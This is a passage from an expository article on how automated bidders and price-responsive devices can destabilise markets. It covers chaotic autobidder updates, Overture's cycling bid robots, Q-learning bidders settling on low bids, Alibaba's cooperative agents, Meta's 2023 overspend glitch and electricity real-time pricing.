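A cycle of three rounds is enough to prove chaos, by a theorem that Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke published in 1975. Suppose the multiplier goes from a to b to c and back to a, with a < b < c. The range from a to b is "low" and the range from b to c is "high". The rule moves the ends of the low range to b and c, so it stretches that range across the whole high range. It moves the ends of the high range to c and a, so it stretches that range across both. So for any sequence of highs and lows without two lows in a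 row, some starting multiplier follows it exactly. Those sequences include cycles of every length and endless ones that never repeat.

Anagnostides and colleagues proved that such a three-round cycle exists whenever η is at least 1 and at least ln(3v − 1)/(v − 1). For v = 2, the threshold is ln 5, or about 1.61. The irregular run at 1.5 is below this threshold, so the evidence for chaos there is numerical. Even where the theorem applies, the chaotic starting points may be so rare that a randomly chosen start never shows the behavior.

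Biologists call this equation the Ricker model and use it to describe fish stocks in which crowded generations leave fewer offspring than sparse ones. Results about the model therefore also apply here, including proofs that tiny initial differences become large.

These results all require the two bidders to start with exactly the same multiplier. As with continuous adjustment, any gap between them grows, by a factor of about 1 + ηv per round, which is 2.8 at η = 0.9. A gap of 0.001 would pass 1 in about seven rounds, so a small initial difference would disrupt even the run in the table that settles. Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their three-round result. They present the link to the Ricker model as free of it, but that link uses the same market with rescaled values.

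Their other example is sturdier because it has only one bidder. An advertiser faces a large number of items that it values equally, with reserve prices spread evenly from zero upward. With a multiplier of m, it wins items worth m in total and pays m²/2, so its slack is m − m²/2 and its best multiplier is 2. This time the bidder adds η times its slack to the multiplier instead of scaling it:

m next = m + η(m − m²/2).

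After rescaling, this is the logistic map, probably the best-known example of chaos: x next = r x(1 − x), with r = η + 1. The bids settle if η is below 2 and become chaotic from about 2.57. The advertiser overshoots its own target even though prices are fixed and no rival reacts.

Stability also depends on the form of the update. If the two bidders in the first market add η times their slack, the rule becomes m + η(v − m), which is the battery rule with k = η. Simulations of this rule showed no chaos.

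### Who pays for the swings

In the two-bidder market, both advertisers always bid highest on their preferred items, so the total value they win is 4 in every round, at any learning rate. Revenue is 2m, which swings between about 0.2 and 9.2 in the run at η = 1.5, but Anagnostides and colleagues found in simulations that it still averages 4. As with continuous adjustment, the average slack approaches zero over time, so the average price approaches 2, which is what each item is worth to its buyer.

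The one-bidder market does lose value when bids become chaotic. When the bids settle, value and revenue are both 2. Their averages stay close to 2 in a regular cycle, but Anagnostides and colleagues describe both as "highly suboptimal" under chaos. They give no figure in the text, but both averages can be calculated from known properties of the logistic map at η = 3, the top of the chaotic range. Each is 4/3, so the advertiser's value and the seller's revenue are a third lower than when the bids settle.

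The loss comes from the curve in the payment. The update rule still brings the average slack to zero, so the average of m must equal the average of m²/2. Solving for the average gives

average value = 1 + √(1 − variance of m).

Swings in the bid make the average payment rise faster than the average value, so the bidder has to bid lower overall to stay on target. But in the two-bidder market, payment rises linearly with m and value does not depend on m, so the effects of the swings cancel out.

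### A floor under the multiplier

Bidding below true value never helps an autobidder in a second-price auction, so a designer might forbid multipliers below 1. Anagnostides and colleagues found that this rule removes the chaos from the two-bidder market. At high learning rates, the bids settle into a two-step cycle instead.

The floor is expensive for the advertisers. At η = 1.5, the multiplier rises from 1 to 4.48, and the next correction would lower it to 0.11, but the floor stops it at 1. Each advertiser then pays 1 and 4.48 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.74 for an item worth 2. The floor rules out the very low bids that would have made up for the overpayment, so the advertisers miss their return target by more than a quarter, while the platform's average revenue rises from 4 to about 5.5. This calculation assumes that each bidder discards the part of the correction that the floor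 cut off. A bidder that kept a record of its past losses could still make up for them.

### At least half of the best total

For certain bidding rules, guarantees from Gaitonde and colleagues, and from Lucier and co-authors in *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints*, limit how much value instability can destroy in a larger market. Both guarantee half of the optimal liquid welfare, which is the most that advertisers would be willing to pay in total for what they win. For example, an advertiser that wants $5 of sales per dollar spent would be willing to pay $120 for $600 of sales, but if its budget is $100, it adds only $100 to the total.

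Suppose each bidder has a budget, lowers its bids when it spends faster than planned, raises them when it spends more slowly, and never bids above its value. Over any stretch in which it bids below value, overspending and underspending nearly cancel, so it spends at about its planned rate. A bidder therefore either uses up most of its budget, and contributes nearly all it can to liquid welfare, or often bids its full value. If it bids its full value and loses, the winner pays at least as much as the value it missed. The best possible liquid welfare is thus at most the achieved liquid welfare plus total payments. Since total payments cannot exceed the achieved liquid welfare, the best possible is at most twice the achieved, apart from a small error term whose share of the total shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

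This argument holds however the bids swing, but it requires every advertiser to use a rule of this kind. The version with return targets also needs small learning rates, roughly 1/√T for T rounds, or about 0.001 for a million rounds. The chaotic examples use much larger rates, so the guarantee does not cover them. Lucier and colleagues simulated 16 bidders over 9,000 rounds. The multipliers did not always settle, yet the researchers' rule met every advertiser's constraints and achieved about the same liquid welfare as the other rules they tried.

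The choice of rule can still matter. Gaitonde and colleagues ran simulations based on auction data from Microsoft's Bing. Bidders that scaled their multipliers had lower liquid welfare and higher regret than bidders that adjusted them by addition. Regret is the value a bidder gives up compared with the best fixed multiplier in hindsight.

A guarantee on total welfare does little to protect a small advertiser. Suppose one company could contribute $1 million to liquid welfare and a hundred small shops could contribute $1,000 each. If the shops won nothing, the market would still reach 91 percent of the maximum. *Individual Welfare Guarantees in the Autobidding World with Machine-learned Advice* (2022) gives lower bounds for single advertisers, but they depend on the welfare of the advertiser's competitors. A shop that faces much larger rivals may therefore get a guarantee too weak to be useful.

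Averages over time can mislead in the same way. In the run at η = 1.5, the average price over the first ten rounds is 1.97, close to the item's value of 2. But an advertiser whose campaign lasted only the first two rounds would have paid 2.74 on average. The swings are more likely to even out for large advertisers with long campaigns.

Slower learning does not always help the individual bidder either. *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (2026) reproduces the cycling that Paes Leme and colleagues found, then has bidders adjust their multipliers in steps. With a fixed learning rate, the multipliers keep oscillating whether bidders update them by addition or by scaling. With a learning rate of about 1/√T, each bidder's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average regret per round does not shrink toward zero. Small steps prevent overshooting but cannot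 remove a cycle caused by the market's structure.

### How fast real bidders adjust

There is little published evidence on how often commercial bidders update, and even less on how large their steps are. Most of it concerns budget pacing, which spreads spending over the day by scaling bids down with a multiplier of at most 1. *Feedback Control of Real-Time Display Advertising* (2016) describes bidding controls that change periodically and stay fixed in between, as in the models above. *Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (2020) describes a bidding platform that updates once an hour. The platform multiplies its pacing factor by the exponential of a weighted spending error, which is close in form to the two-bidder rule. Its developers found this version stable after tuning it in offline simulations.

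At the fast end, *Stability and Controllability of Revenue Systems via the Bode Approach* (Niu and Chen, 2025) models pacing at the social media company Snap with a 10-second cycle, or 8,640 updates a day. Niu and Chen calculated that the loop would be unstable without a damping controller, because spending reacts strongly to the multiplier. The example settings they plot for the controller would correct only about 0.14 percent of a spending gap per cycle. If production settings are close to these, they are far below the level at which the simple models become unstable.

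The best direct evidence comes from live auctions at the same company. Apparaju, Niu and Qi (2025), in *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing*, compared Snap's existing controller with a new one that takes larger steps when spending is further off plan. They tested it on campaigns with small budgets, where a slight change in the multiplier can change spending a great deal. The figures show the change relative to the existing controller:

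| Version of the new controller | Pacing error | Volatility of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard steps | +88% | +133% |
| Spending averaged over 20 updates | +173% | +210% |
| Multiplier averaged over 10 updates | +70% | −3% |
| Smaller steps | −13% | −54% |

With standard steps, the multiplier went into a limit cycle, and spending surged above plan and then collapsed. Averaging the spending data, which was intended to reduce these swings, made them worse because the readings were older, as the calculation for delayed battery controllers would predict. Smaller steps worked best once spending was steady, but while campaigns were starting up, a slowed version of the controller took nearly half a day to reach a steady state, and the campaigns spent far too little in the meantime.

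The trade-off is similar in theory. In the model of *Robust Temporal Guarantees in Budgeted Sequential Auctions* (2026), bids end up within a distance of balance that is proportional to the learning rate η, and this takes time proportional to (1/η) ln(1/η). Cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the remaining error about ten times smaller and the wait about twenty times longer.

The Snap tests show that adjustment steps can be too large in a live ad market, and that small advertisers are most at risk. They do not show that autobidders destabilize one another, since a single controller can overshoot even when its rivals behave normally. Apparaju and colleagues do not report the update interval or the step sizes, so outsiders cannot calculate how close the existing controller is to becoming unstable.

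## Bidding wars, falling bids and platforms that learn from their bidders

The clearest record of bidding programs driving one another's bids comes from Overture, a search advertising company that Yahoo! bought in 2003. Overture sold positions beside its search results in first-price auctions and charged for each click. Advertisers could change their bids at any time, and some used software to do this. Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007) studied a year of these bids in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*.

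### Two robots and one cent

Overture's bidding robot asked the advertiser for a maximum price per click. It raised the bid in steps of one cent to reach the highest position within that limit, and lowered the bid whenever it could do so without losing the position. In an example from Edelman and Ostrovsky, a click is worth 60 cents to advertiser A and 80 cents to advertiser B, and the lowest allowed bid is 5 cents. If both use robots, one cycle runs like this:

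| Move | A's bid | B's bid | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5¢ | 6¢ | B holds the top position as cheaply as it can |
| 2 | 7¢ | 6¢ | A outbids B by a cent |
| 3 | 7¢ | 8¢ | B outbids A by a cent |
| … | … | … | The climb continues |
| 55 | 59¢ | 60¢ | A would have to bid 61¢, which is above its limit |
| 56 | 5¢ | 60¢ | A drops to the minimum and keeps second position |
| 57 | 5¢ | 6¢ | B drops too, and the cycle starts again |

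A drops back because it also pays for clicks in second position, where a bid of 5 cents is enough when only two advertisers compete. B then has no reason to keep paying 60 cents. No pair of bids would make both robots stop, so this market has no equilibrium. The climb is a spiral because each raise causes the next, and the drop at the top turns it into a repeating cycle.

Each robot follows a fixed rule and learns nothing. It looks for the lowest bid that holds a position, which depends on the rival's bid. The convergence that Paes Leme and colleagues proved for return-seeking autobidders in first-price auctions therefore does not apply here.

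The bids form a sawtooth pattern when plotted over time. Edelman and Ostrovsky had data on every bid in 1,000 of Overture's top markets from June 2002 to June 2003, and found this pattern for most keywords at most times. In one market they plot, the robot that stopped raising its bid lowered it only to one cent above the third-highest bid, so the third-highest bid set the bottom of the cycle.

The example suggests a large loss for the platform. If the price of the top position stays at each step from 5 to 60 cents for an equal time, it averages 32.5 cents. A second-price auction with truthful bids would bring in 60 cents. Advertiser A also holds the top position about half the time, although B values it more.

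To estimate the actual loss, Edelman and Ostrovsky compared Overture's revenue with what a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction would have earned. A VCG auction charges each advertiser for the value that the others lose because it takes part, which gives everyone a reason to bid truthfully. They treated an advertiser's highest bid in a week as its true value. VCG revenue was 7 percent higher than Overture's for keywords with at least ten bidders on average, but 34 percent lower across all keywords.

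By this estimate, Overture's cycling auctions therefore earned more on most keywords than the alternative would have. Edelman and Ostrovsky give more weight to the popular keywords because the number of bidders was growing. They call their figures lower bounds because an advertiser may never have bid its full value. The evidence that the robots cycled is much stronger than the evidence about what the cycling cost.

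By 2005 both Google and Yahoo! used auctions based on the second-price rule. Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top ad for ten keywords about every seven minutes for twelve days, and on each search engine it still changed after a median of 14 minutes. For "arthritis" on Google, one advertiser repeatedly regained the top position within minutes of losing it, while its rival often took hours to respond. It looks like a fast robot was competing with a slower one or a person, but the researchers had no bid data and could not rule out a technical cause.

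### Learners that settle on low bids

Learning agents can produce the opposite problem, in which bids stay far below what the item is worth. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two Q-learning programs that compete for the same item up to a million times. The item is worth 1 to each of them, and they can bid 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95. Each program's estimate for a bid, Q, covers profit now and later, and after bidding b the program updates the estimate for b alone:

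Q(b) next = (1 − α) Q(b) + α (profit + γ × highest Q).

The learning rate, α, is 0.05, and the discount factor, γ, which is the weight on future profit, is 0.99. A program usually makes the bid with the highest estimate. It tries a random bid 2.5 percent of the time at first, and less and less often after that. All the estimates start higher than any bid could earn, so the programs try every bid early on. They keep no record of what each bidder did in past auctions, so they cannot follow a plan to punish a rival.

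In an equilibrium of a single auction, both programs would bid 0.95 under either price rule. In 1,000 runs of the second-price auction, they did bid 0.95, and average revenue was 0.95. In the first-price auction, they settled on much lower bids, and average revenue was 0.24.

Suppose both programs bid 0.30 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and makes 0.35 per auction on average. One of them then tries 0.35, wins every time and makes 0.65. The other makes nothing, so it tries other bids and eventually bids 0.35 too, and each then makes only 0.325. But their estimates for 0.30 date from when both were bidding it, so 0.30 looks better and they drift back, acting on out-of-date information as the battery controllers with delayed measurements do.

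First-price auctions also push bids down directly, because the winner saves money by bidding just above its rival. If one program experiments with lower bids, the other has a reason to lower its own. In a second-price auction, the winner would save nothing by doing so and can keep its bid unchanged.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation against several others. Allowing the programs to experiment only with neighboring bids changed little, so the low bids do not arise because the programs struggle to find profitable deviations. Bids in the second-price auction did not stay low when both programs started at 0.40, provided that they experimented enough. When the researchers added an artificial push toward low bids, revenue fell in both kinds of auction. They also tried payment rules between those of the two auctions, and low bids became more common as the winner's own bid counted for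 more. The change to the payment rule that steadied the three-bidder ring could therefore lower the bids of programs like these.

Banchio and Skrzypacz propose telling both programs the lowest bid that would have won. Each program can then work out what every bid would have earned and update all 19 estimates after each auction. If the rival bids 0.35, a bid of 0.30 would have earned nothing, so the program lowers its estimate for 0.30, and the programs no longer drift back down. In 500 simulations, bids rose to about 0.90. Google began giving bidders this information when it switched Ad Manager to first-price auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that more complex programs might use the same information to monitor each other and keep bids low.

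### Which learners keep bids low

In later simulations, the low bids depended on the programs' settings. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, 2023) reproduced them with the original settings. The programs instead reached the equilibrium when the estimates started at zero and the rate of experimentation stayed constant. A discount factor of 0.25 also brought bids closer to the equilibrium.

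The update rule helps explain why the discount factor matters. If the bid a program rates highest starts to lose, its estimated value shrinks by a fraction α(1 − γ) per auction. The decrease is 0.05 percent with the original settings and 3.75 percent with the lower discount factor, so a program with γ = 0.99 takes far longer to switch away from a bid that used to win.

Markets that mixed algorithms were also more competitive. When a Q-learner faced Exp3, a standard method that shifts probability toward bids that have earned more, the Q-learner ended up at the equilibrium. All but a few of the other combinations did too. Bichler and colleagues conclude that collusion among such bidders is the exception. They add that revenue might fall after a switch to first-price auctions even without collusion, because bidders that maximize return on investment pay less in those auctions even in equilibrium,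 so low revenue is not evidence of collusion.

In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023, latest version March 2026), Rawat varied ten settings at once in 1,024 simulations of Q-learning bidders. Average revenue was 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price auctions, a difference that chance could easily explain. Going from two bidders to four raised revenue by 21 percent of the average.

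Banchio and Skrzypacz studied two patient bidders that update one estimate at a time, and an average over many settings could hide a problem specific to that case. For two such bidders with a discount factor of 0.95, Rawat's main estimates imply that first-price revenue is only about 0.02 lower, averaged over the remaining settings, whereas Banchio and Skrzypacz found a gap of 0.71. Their result therefore probably depends on several further details, such as the high starting estimates and the even higher discount factor.

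Evidence for the remedy is mixed. In Rawat's simulations, showing bidders the previous winning bid raised revenue by about 4 percent, but updating all the estimates at once lowered it. First-price revenue also depended on the type of program. It was lower by about a fifth of the average with one kind of learner that takes the circumstances of each auction into account, but higher with budget-pacing programs, which are closer to what large platforms use. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of research on sellers' programs, finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in actual pricing.

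Theory explains part of this pattern. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, studied two sellers that repeatedly set prices. They proved that prices end up close to the competitive level if both programs learn to avoid any price that some other price has beaten in nearly every past round. Exp3 and many other standard methods do this. A Q-learner that takes the last round's prices into account may not, because it can accept a loss now for later profit.

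The proof eliminates, one by one, the prices that are worse than some alternative whatever the rival does. In a first-price ad auction, all losing bids earn nothing, so no bid is worse than another against every possible rival bid, and the elimination cannot begin. The theorem therefore does not guarantee competitive bids in ad auctions. Nisan and Zerah also proved that low regret alone does not prevent collusion between sellers.

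Low bids can benefit shoppers. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) models sellers whose Q-learning programs choose both product prices and ad bids. Colluding sellers would cut their bids to the minimum, which saves on advertising without changing who gets the customers. When enough shoppers consider only the first listing, this saving lowers prices more than collusion raises them, so products cost less than under full competition. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) describes how other researchers have since put language-model bidders into Banchio and Skrzypacz's auction.

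### Alibaba's cooperating bidders

A platform that runs the autobidders can choose their objectives. In *A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested two objectives for the Chinese retailer Alibaba: having each agent compete to maximize the value it wins within its budget, and having all agents cooperate to maximize the total value the group wins.

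In a simulation with two agents and ample budgets, the cooperating pair won a total value of 64, compared with 56 to 58 for the competing pair. The platform's revenue was 26 to 30 with the cooperating pair and 69 to 85 with the competing pair, because the cooperating agents had learned to bid low and save their budgets. Unlike Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs, these agents had a shared goal from the start, which did not include the platform's revenue. They bid low even though the winner paid the second-highest bid, so the second-price rule does not prevent low bids by agents that share a reward.

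Wen and colleagues made two changes. First, they divided the total reward among the agents according to their bids:

agent i's share = exp(bᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(bⱼ/τ).

If two agents bid 3 and 2, the higher bidder gets 73 percent of the reward when τ = 1 and only 52 percent when τ = 10. The agents compete when τ is small and cooperate when it is large.

The second change was to train each bidding agent against a "bar agent", which sets a minimum bid for the bidding agent. If the bid falls below this bar, both agents get nothing. If it reaches the bar, the bidding agent gets its share of the reward and the bar agent gets the auction payment. The bar agent therefore gains by raising the bar as high as the bidding agent will still match. After training, the platform removes the bar agents, but the bidding agents keep the bidding habits they learned.

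Wen and colleagues then ran simulations on six hours of data from Alibaba's search auctions:

| Training | Revenue, equal budgets | Total value, equal budgets | Revenue, unequal budgets | Total value, unequal budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 86.8 | 104.1 | 85.0 | 99.6 |
| Cooperating | 66.9 | 104.3 | 52.9 | 103.0 |
| Mixed, with bar agents | 80.6 | 105.3 | 69.0 | 103.4 |

Cooperation lowered revenue by 23 percent with equal budgets and by 38 percent with unequal ones. The mixed method recovered much of that loss. With equal budgets, total value varied no more between methods than among the three training runs of each method, so only the results with unequal budgets suggest that cooperation helps advertisers.

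A live test on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, covered 1 percent of traffic for five days in early 2021. Compared with competing agents, the mixed method raised total value by 4.6 percent and lowered revenue by 3.9 percent. The bar agents had reduced the revenue that the platform lost when agents cooperated, but they had not eliminated the loss.

### Click predictions and the ads that nobody sees

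The platform is often a learning agent itself. Search engines commonly rank ads by the bid times the predicted chance of a click. They learn to predict clicks from the ads they have shown, so their past choices determine what they can learn next. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) uses experiments on Microsoft's Bing to show how causal inference can predict the effect of a change in such a system, where a simple reading of past data could mislead.

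In an invented example of this loop, ads A and B both bid $1 per click. People would click A 5 percent of the time and B 4 percent. But A is new and got only 2 clicks in its first 100 displays, so the platform predicts 2 percent for A and, correctly, 4 percent for B. B wins every auction. Because A is no longer displayed, the platform collects no more data about it and the prediction stays at 2 percent.

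The mistake also lowers the price. Under a second-price rule adjusted for click rates, B pays 50 cents per click (2% × $1 ÷ 4%), just enough to match A's score. The platform earns 2 cents per display. With correct predictions, A would win and pay 80 cents per click, and the platform would earn 4 cents per display.

An overestimate would correct itself, because the platform would show the ad and record few clicks. An underestimate lasts because it prevents the displays that would disprove it. The feedback factor is 1, so the error neither grows, as it would in a spiral, nor dies out. A's autobidder could break the loop by bidding more than $2, if its goal allows that, or the platform could occasionally show ads at random. A thousand displays would bring A about 50 clicks, enough to show that a prediction of 2 percent is too low.

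### Reserve prices that follow the bids down

A platform that sets its reserve price according to past bids gives bidders a reason to bid less. Suppose one advertiser has no serious rivals, and the value of an impression to it varies evenly between $0 and $10. The platform's most profitable reserve price is then $5, half the highest value. The platform doesn't know the values, so each week it sets the reserve at half the previous week's highest bid.

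If the advertiser bids its true values, the reserve is $5. It wins the half of the impressions worth more than $5, and its profit averages $1.25 per impression on offer. If it cuts all its bids by 20 percent, the reserve is still $5 in the first week, so it loses the impressions worth between $5 and $6.25 and its profit falls to $1.17. But its highest bid was only $8, so the next reserve is $4. The advertiser again wins every impression worth more than $5, pays $1 less for each, and its profit rises to $1.75.

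The same tactic works again the following week, because the platform treats each cut as a sign that values have fallen. After ten cuts of 20 percent, the reserve is about 54 cents. The bidder and the platform each respond sensibly to what they observe, and their responses create a spiral.

The spiral occurs only if a bidder is willing to give up some profit now for more later and is large enough to affect the reserve price. In a market with many advertisers, one bidder's lower bids barely change next week's reserve, so that bidder loses impressions and gains almost nothing. Rival bids also keep the price up where competition is strong. The risk is therefore greatest in thin markets, where the reserve price also matters most to the platform.

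A fixed reserve avoids the loop because bidders cannot push it down. When Banchio and Skrzypacz set one at 0.20 in their first-price simulation, the Q-learners' bids rose but stayed well below 0.95. Alibaba's bar agents learn from bids only during training, so an advertiser cannot influence them by bidding low in a live auction. Bichler and colleagues report that advertisers in second-price auctions found price floors opaque and suspected sellers of manipulation.

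### Faults on live platforms

Known failures of ad platforms have mostly started with ordinary errors. Shortly before the 2020 US election, Facebook wrongly blocked ads from both presidential campaigns. Joe Biden's campaign said it had lost $500,000 in donations as a result, according to Fortune (2020). Facebook blamed a technical glitch and advertisers' confusion about its rules, and did not mention bidding agents reacting to each other.

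Digiday's *Post-Facebook outage, ad buyers are grappling with out-of-control costs* reports that clients of the agency VaynerMedia spent 15 to 30 percent less in the two days after a Facebook outage, as costs rose. The auctions then began to return to normal for the agency's larger advertisers. The outage caused the disturbance, and the bidders' responses, whatever they were, did not sustain it.

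The largest of these incidents happened on April 23, 2023, at Facebook's parent company, Meta. Campaigns began spending rapidly overnight, and some spent more than twice their daily limit, according to AdExchanger's *More Than A Bug?*. Advertisers said the problem started at about 2 a.m. Eastern time, but Meta listed the start as two hours later in a notice reproduced in Value Added Resource's *Facebook Ads Glitch Sends Brands Into Panic* (2023). Meta temporarily stopped serving ads on its Audience Network, which places ads in other companies' apps and sites.

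A software error at Meta pushed a day's worth of advertising into the early morning, so campaigns competed for a small audience all at once and drove up prices in the auction. Meta publicly admitted only a "technical issue", but its account managers told advertisers that the platform had a bug. The head of the analytics firm Varos described the result as a "bidding war for nothing". MediaPost's *Advertisers Advised To Pursue Meta For Refunds For Delivery, Overspend Glitch* cites figures from Varos, which tracked about 3,000 advertisers. Around 36 percent of them paid at least double the usual price per thousand impressions, and another third saw significant increases.

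The price rise was a case of synchronization, because many campaigns spent at the same moment for the same reason. It would also have been a spiral if higher prices had led the bidding software to bid still more, but none of the reports gives evidence of that. Some reactions worked against a spiral. As advertisers switched off their campaigns, a few larger brands came in to take advantage of the weaker competition.

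Reports disagree about whether the bug also disabled cost caps. Many advertisers set these caps to limit what they pay per result, which makes the software spend less when prices rise. MediaPost says that companies with cost caps were not affected. AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn’t) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error* says that the caps stopped working, and describes a clothing merchant who usually spent $50 to $150 on a Sunday. She relied on the cap and had set her daily budget at $10,000 in case of an exceptional day. The platform spent $12,500, which Meta's rules allowed because a campaign could exceed its daily budget by 25 percent. Meta rejected her first request for a refund. It began refunding some advertisers on May 12, but smaller ones complained of much longer waits, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*.

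## Electricity prices that chase the demand they change

An ad exchange collects bids before it sets a price, so it knows how much each bidder will pay. An electricity operator usually gets offers only from power stations, which state the prices at which they will sell. Households and most firms use electricity without bidding for it. If the operator sends its price directly to customers whose devices react to it, it has to set that price without knowing how demand will respond.

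Under real-time pricing, customers pay the current wholesale price of electricity instead of a flat rate. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011) analyzed the resulting feedback loop between price and demand in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*. In their model, the operator and the devices follow fixed rules and learn nothing, but the price can still swing further and further from balance.

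### One interval behind

The operator first forecasts demand for the next interval. A simple and popular method, the persistence forecast, assumes that demand will be the same as in the last interval. The operator then sets the price at marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Thermostats, car chargers and other devices adjust their consumption in response to the price. Their new consumption becomes the next forecast, which determines the next price.

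Let λ be the price, D(λ) the amount that customers use at that price, and c′(x) the marginal cost of producing the amount x. The loop is then

λ next = c′(D(λ)).

The market is in equilibrium at the price that reproduces itself.

In a linear model, suppose the price rises by $0.02 per megawatt-hour for each megawatt of forecast demand, and demand falls by 30 megawatts for each $1 increase in that price. If the price starts $10 too high, customers use 300 megawatts less than they would at equilibrium. The operator uses this low figure as its next forecast and sets the price $6 too low. Customers then use 180 megawatts more than they would at equilibrium, so the next price is $3.60 too high. Each price error is the previous one multiplied by the feedback factor, −0.02 × 30 = −0.6, so the error fades.

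| Fall in demand per dollar | Feedback factor | Starting error | After 1 interval | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 MW | −0.6 | 10 | −6 | 3.6 | −2.2 |
| 60 MW | −1.2 | 10 | −12 | 14.4 | −17.3 |

If customers respond twice as strongly, each correction is larger than the error that caused it, and the swings grow into a spiral. This happens when the response exceeds 50 megawatts per dollar. In practice the swings would eventually stop growing, for instance at a price cap or when the devices have no more consumption to shift.

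A market can also cross the limit without any change in how its customers respond to price. On a hot evening, when only expensive power stations are left, the price might rise by 0.10 dollars for each extra megawatt of demand instead of 0.02. Even the less responsive customers then produce a factor of −3.

### The ratio of elasticities

Real supply and demand curves bend, so no single number of megawatts per dollar describes them. Economists use elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1 percent. Suppose the linear market balances at 2,500 megawatts and 50 dollars. A 1 percent price rise, or 50 cents, cuts demand by 15 megawatts (0.6 percent) and adds 25 megawatts of supply (1 percent). The ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity is 0.6, the same size as the feedback factor.

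Roozbehani and colleagues proved that the price settles from any starting point if this ratio stays below 1 at every possible price:

maximum of |demand elasticity ÷ supply elasticity| < 1.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a market that fails it may still be stable. In one of the paper's examples, some customers ignore the price, and the ordinary ratio reaches 2, but only at prices close to zero. Their fixed demand keeps the price well above that level. At equilibrium the ratio is about 0.86, and the market settles. The paper proves this with a modified definition of elasticity, which gives a maximum ratio of 0.872 for the same market.

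As smarter devices spread, they raise the ratio by increasing demand elasticity while the supply elasticity of the power stations stays the same. Few people will adjust a thermostat to save a few cents, but a program can react to every price change. A battery increases demand elasticity even more because it can switch from charging to discharging, which changes demand by twice its power rating without inconveniencing its owner.

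Customers on flat rates lower the ratio. If half the customers in the 60-megawatt example went back to a flat rate, the factor would return to −0.6. Roozbehani and colleagues therefore expect that a small share of customers on live prices would have no severe effect.

Prices can also be volatile below the limit. The paper's upper bound on volatility is proportional to 1/(1 − ratio), which is 2.5 at a ratio of 0.6 and 10 at a ratio of 0.9. A market close to the limit may therefore turn small random changes in demand into large price swings, although the bound doesn't determine their actual size.

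### A simulated day

Roozbehani and colleagues simulated 24 hours with a new price every five minutes. Without live prices, demand ranged from about 2 to 6 gigawatts. They then made part of the demand respond to the price, kept the average at about 4 gigawatts, and compared volatility, which they measured by summing the relative changes between consecutive intervals.

The most extreme run kept only 7.5 percent of the original fixed demand and used a steep cost curve for the power stations. Volatility was 51.12 times as high as without live prices, and the researchers called the system "practically unstable". Their settings imply a feedback factor of about −1.4 at equilibrium, with demand alternating between roughly 0.3 and 7 gigawatts every five minutes. No real grid could follow such swings, but the model allows them because it doesn't limit how much power stations can produce or how fast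 they can change output.

In a milder run that kept 70 percent of the fixed demand, volatility was still 2.33 times as high. By the same calculation, the factor is about −0.6 at average demand and slightly below −1 in the hours when fixed demand is lowest. When the researchers averaged 50 random runs for each of many settings, volatility rose as the share of fixed demand fell or the other customers became more responsive. They chose the cost and demand curves for illustration rather than estimating them from a real market, so the direction of these results is more informative than their size.

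### Prices announced before and after use

So far, customers have known the price before they use the electricity. Some designs calculate the price afterward, from actual consumption, so devices have to guess it. If every device expects the last price to repeat, the equation and the numbers in the table stay the same.

Customers bear the risk of forecasting errors if the operator sets the price after they use the electricity, but the operator bears it if it announces the price in advance, because it collects that price from customers and owes generators the actual cost.

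Stability then also depends on how the devices forecast prices. In the 60-megawatt example, if half of them forecast the equilibrium price instead of relying on the last price, the factor would halve to −0.6 and the market would settle. But if every device forecast that the latest price change would repeat, even the 30-megawatt market would become unstable, with swings growing by about 58 percent per interval. Roozbehani and colleagues warn that pricing after use could also produce several equilibria, some of them inefficient.

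### How many customers see a live price

One objection is that hardly anyone is in this loop. *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025), from the US federal energy regulator, FERC, counts 18.2 million customers on "dynamic pricing" in 2023, 16.9 percent more than in 2022. That category includes time-of-use rates, which set fixed prices for fixed hours and so cannot react to what customers do. The number of customers on live prices must be smaller, but FERC doesn't report it separately. More than half of the increase came from the Great Lakes region, mostly from one utility in Michigan. RTO Insider's *Has Dynamic Pricing’s Time Come?* describes demand that responds to prices as rare, despite heavy spending on smart meters.

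Much American demand response doesn't follow a live price. During a heat wave in June 2025, PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, cut peak demand by more than 4,000 megawatts by calling on customers enrolled in its programs, according to FERC. Customers who act on such an instruction are not reacting to a price that their own response will change.

So the objection holds for American households for now. It is weaker for companies with large batteries, some of which already have a live price to follow.

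### Belgian batteries and the price of imbalance

In Belgium, companies that trade electricity must keep what they feed into the grid equal to what they take out. If they deviate, they pay or receive an imbalance price, which depends on what the grid operator, Elia, spends on reserves. Elia publishes a provisional price every minute and encourages companies to deviate when doing so helps the grid.

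In *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues (2026) added batteries to a simulation of this market based on 2023 data. Each battery discharges at full power when the price is above one threshold and charges at full power when the price is below another. The price reaches the batteries two minutes late, so they can keep discharging after a shortage has turned into a surplus.

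Balancing costs fell by about 12.5 percent with 200 megawatts of added batteries. Above that level, costs began to rise again because of overshooting, which Elia had to correct with its own reserves. From 450 megawatts, they were higher than with no added batteries.
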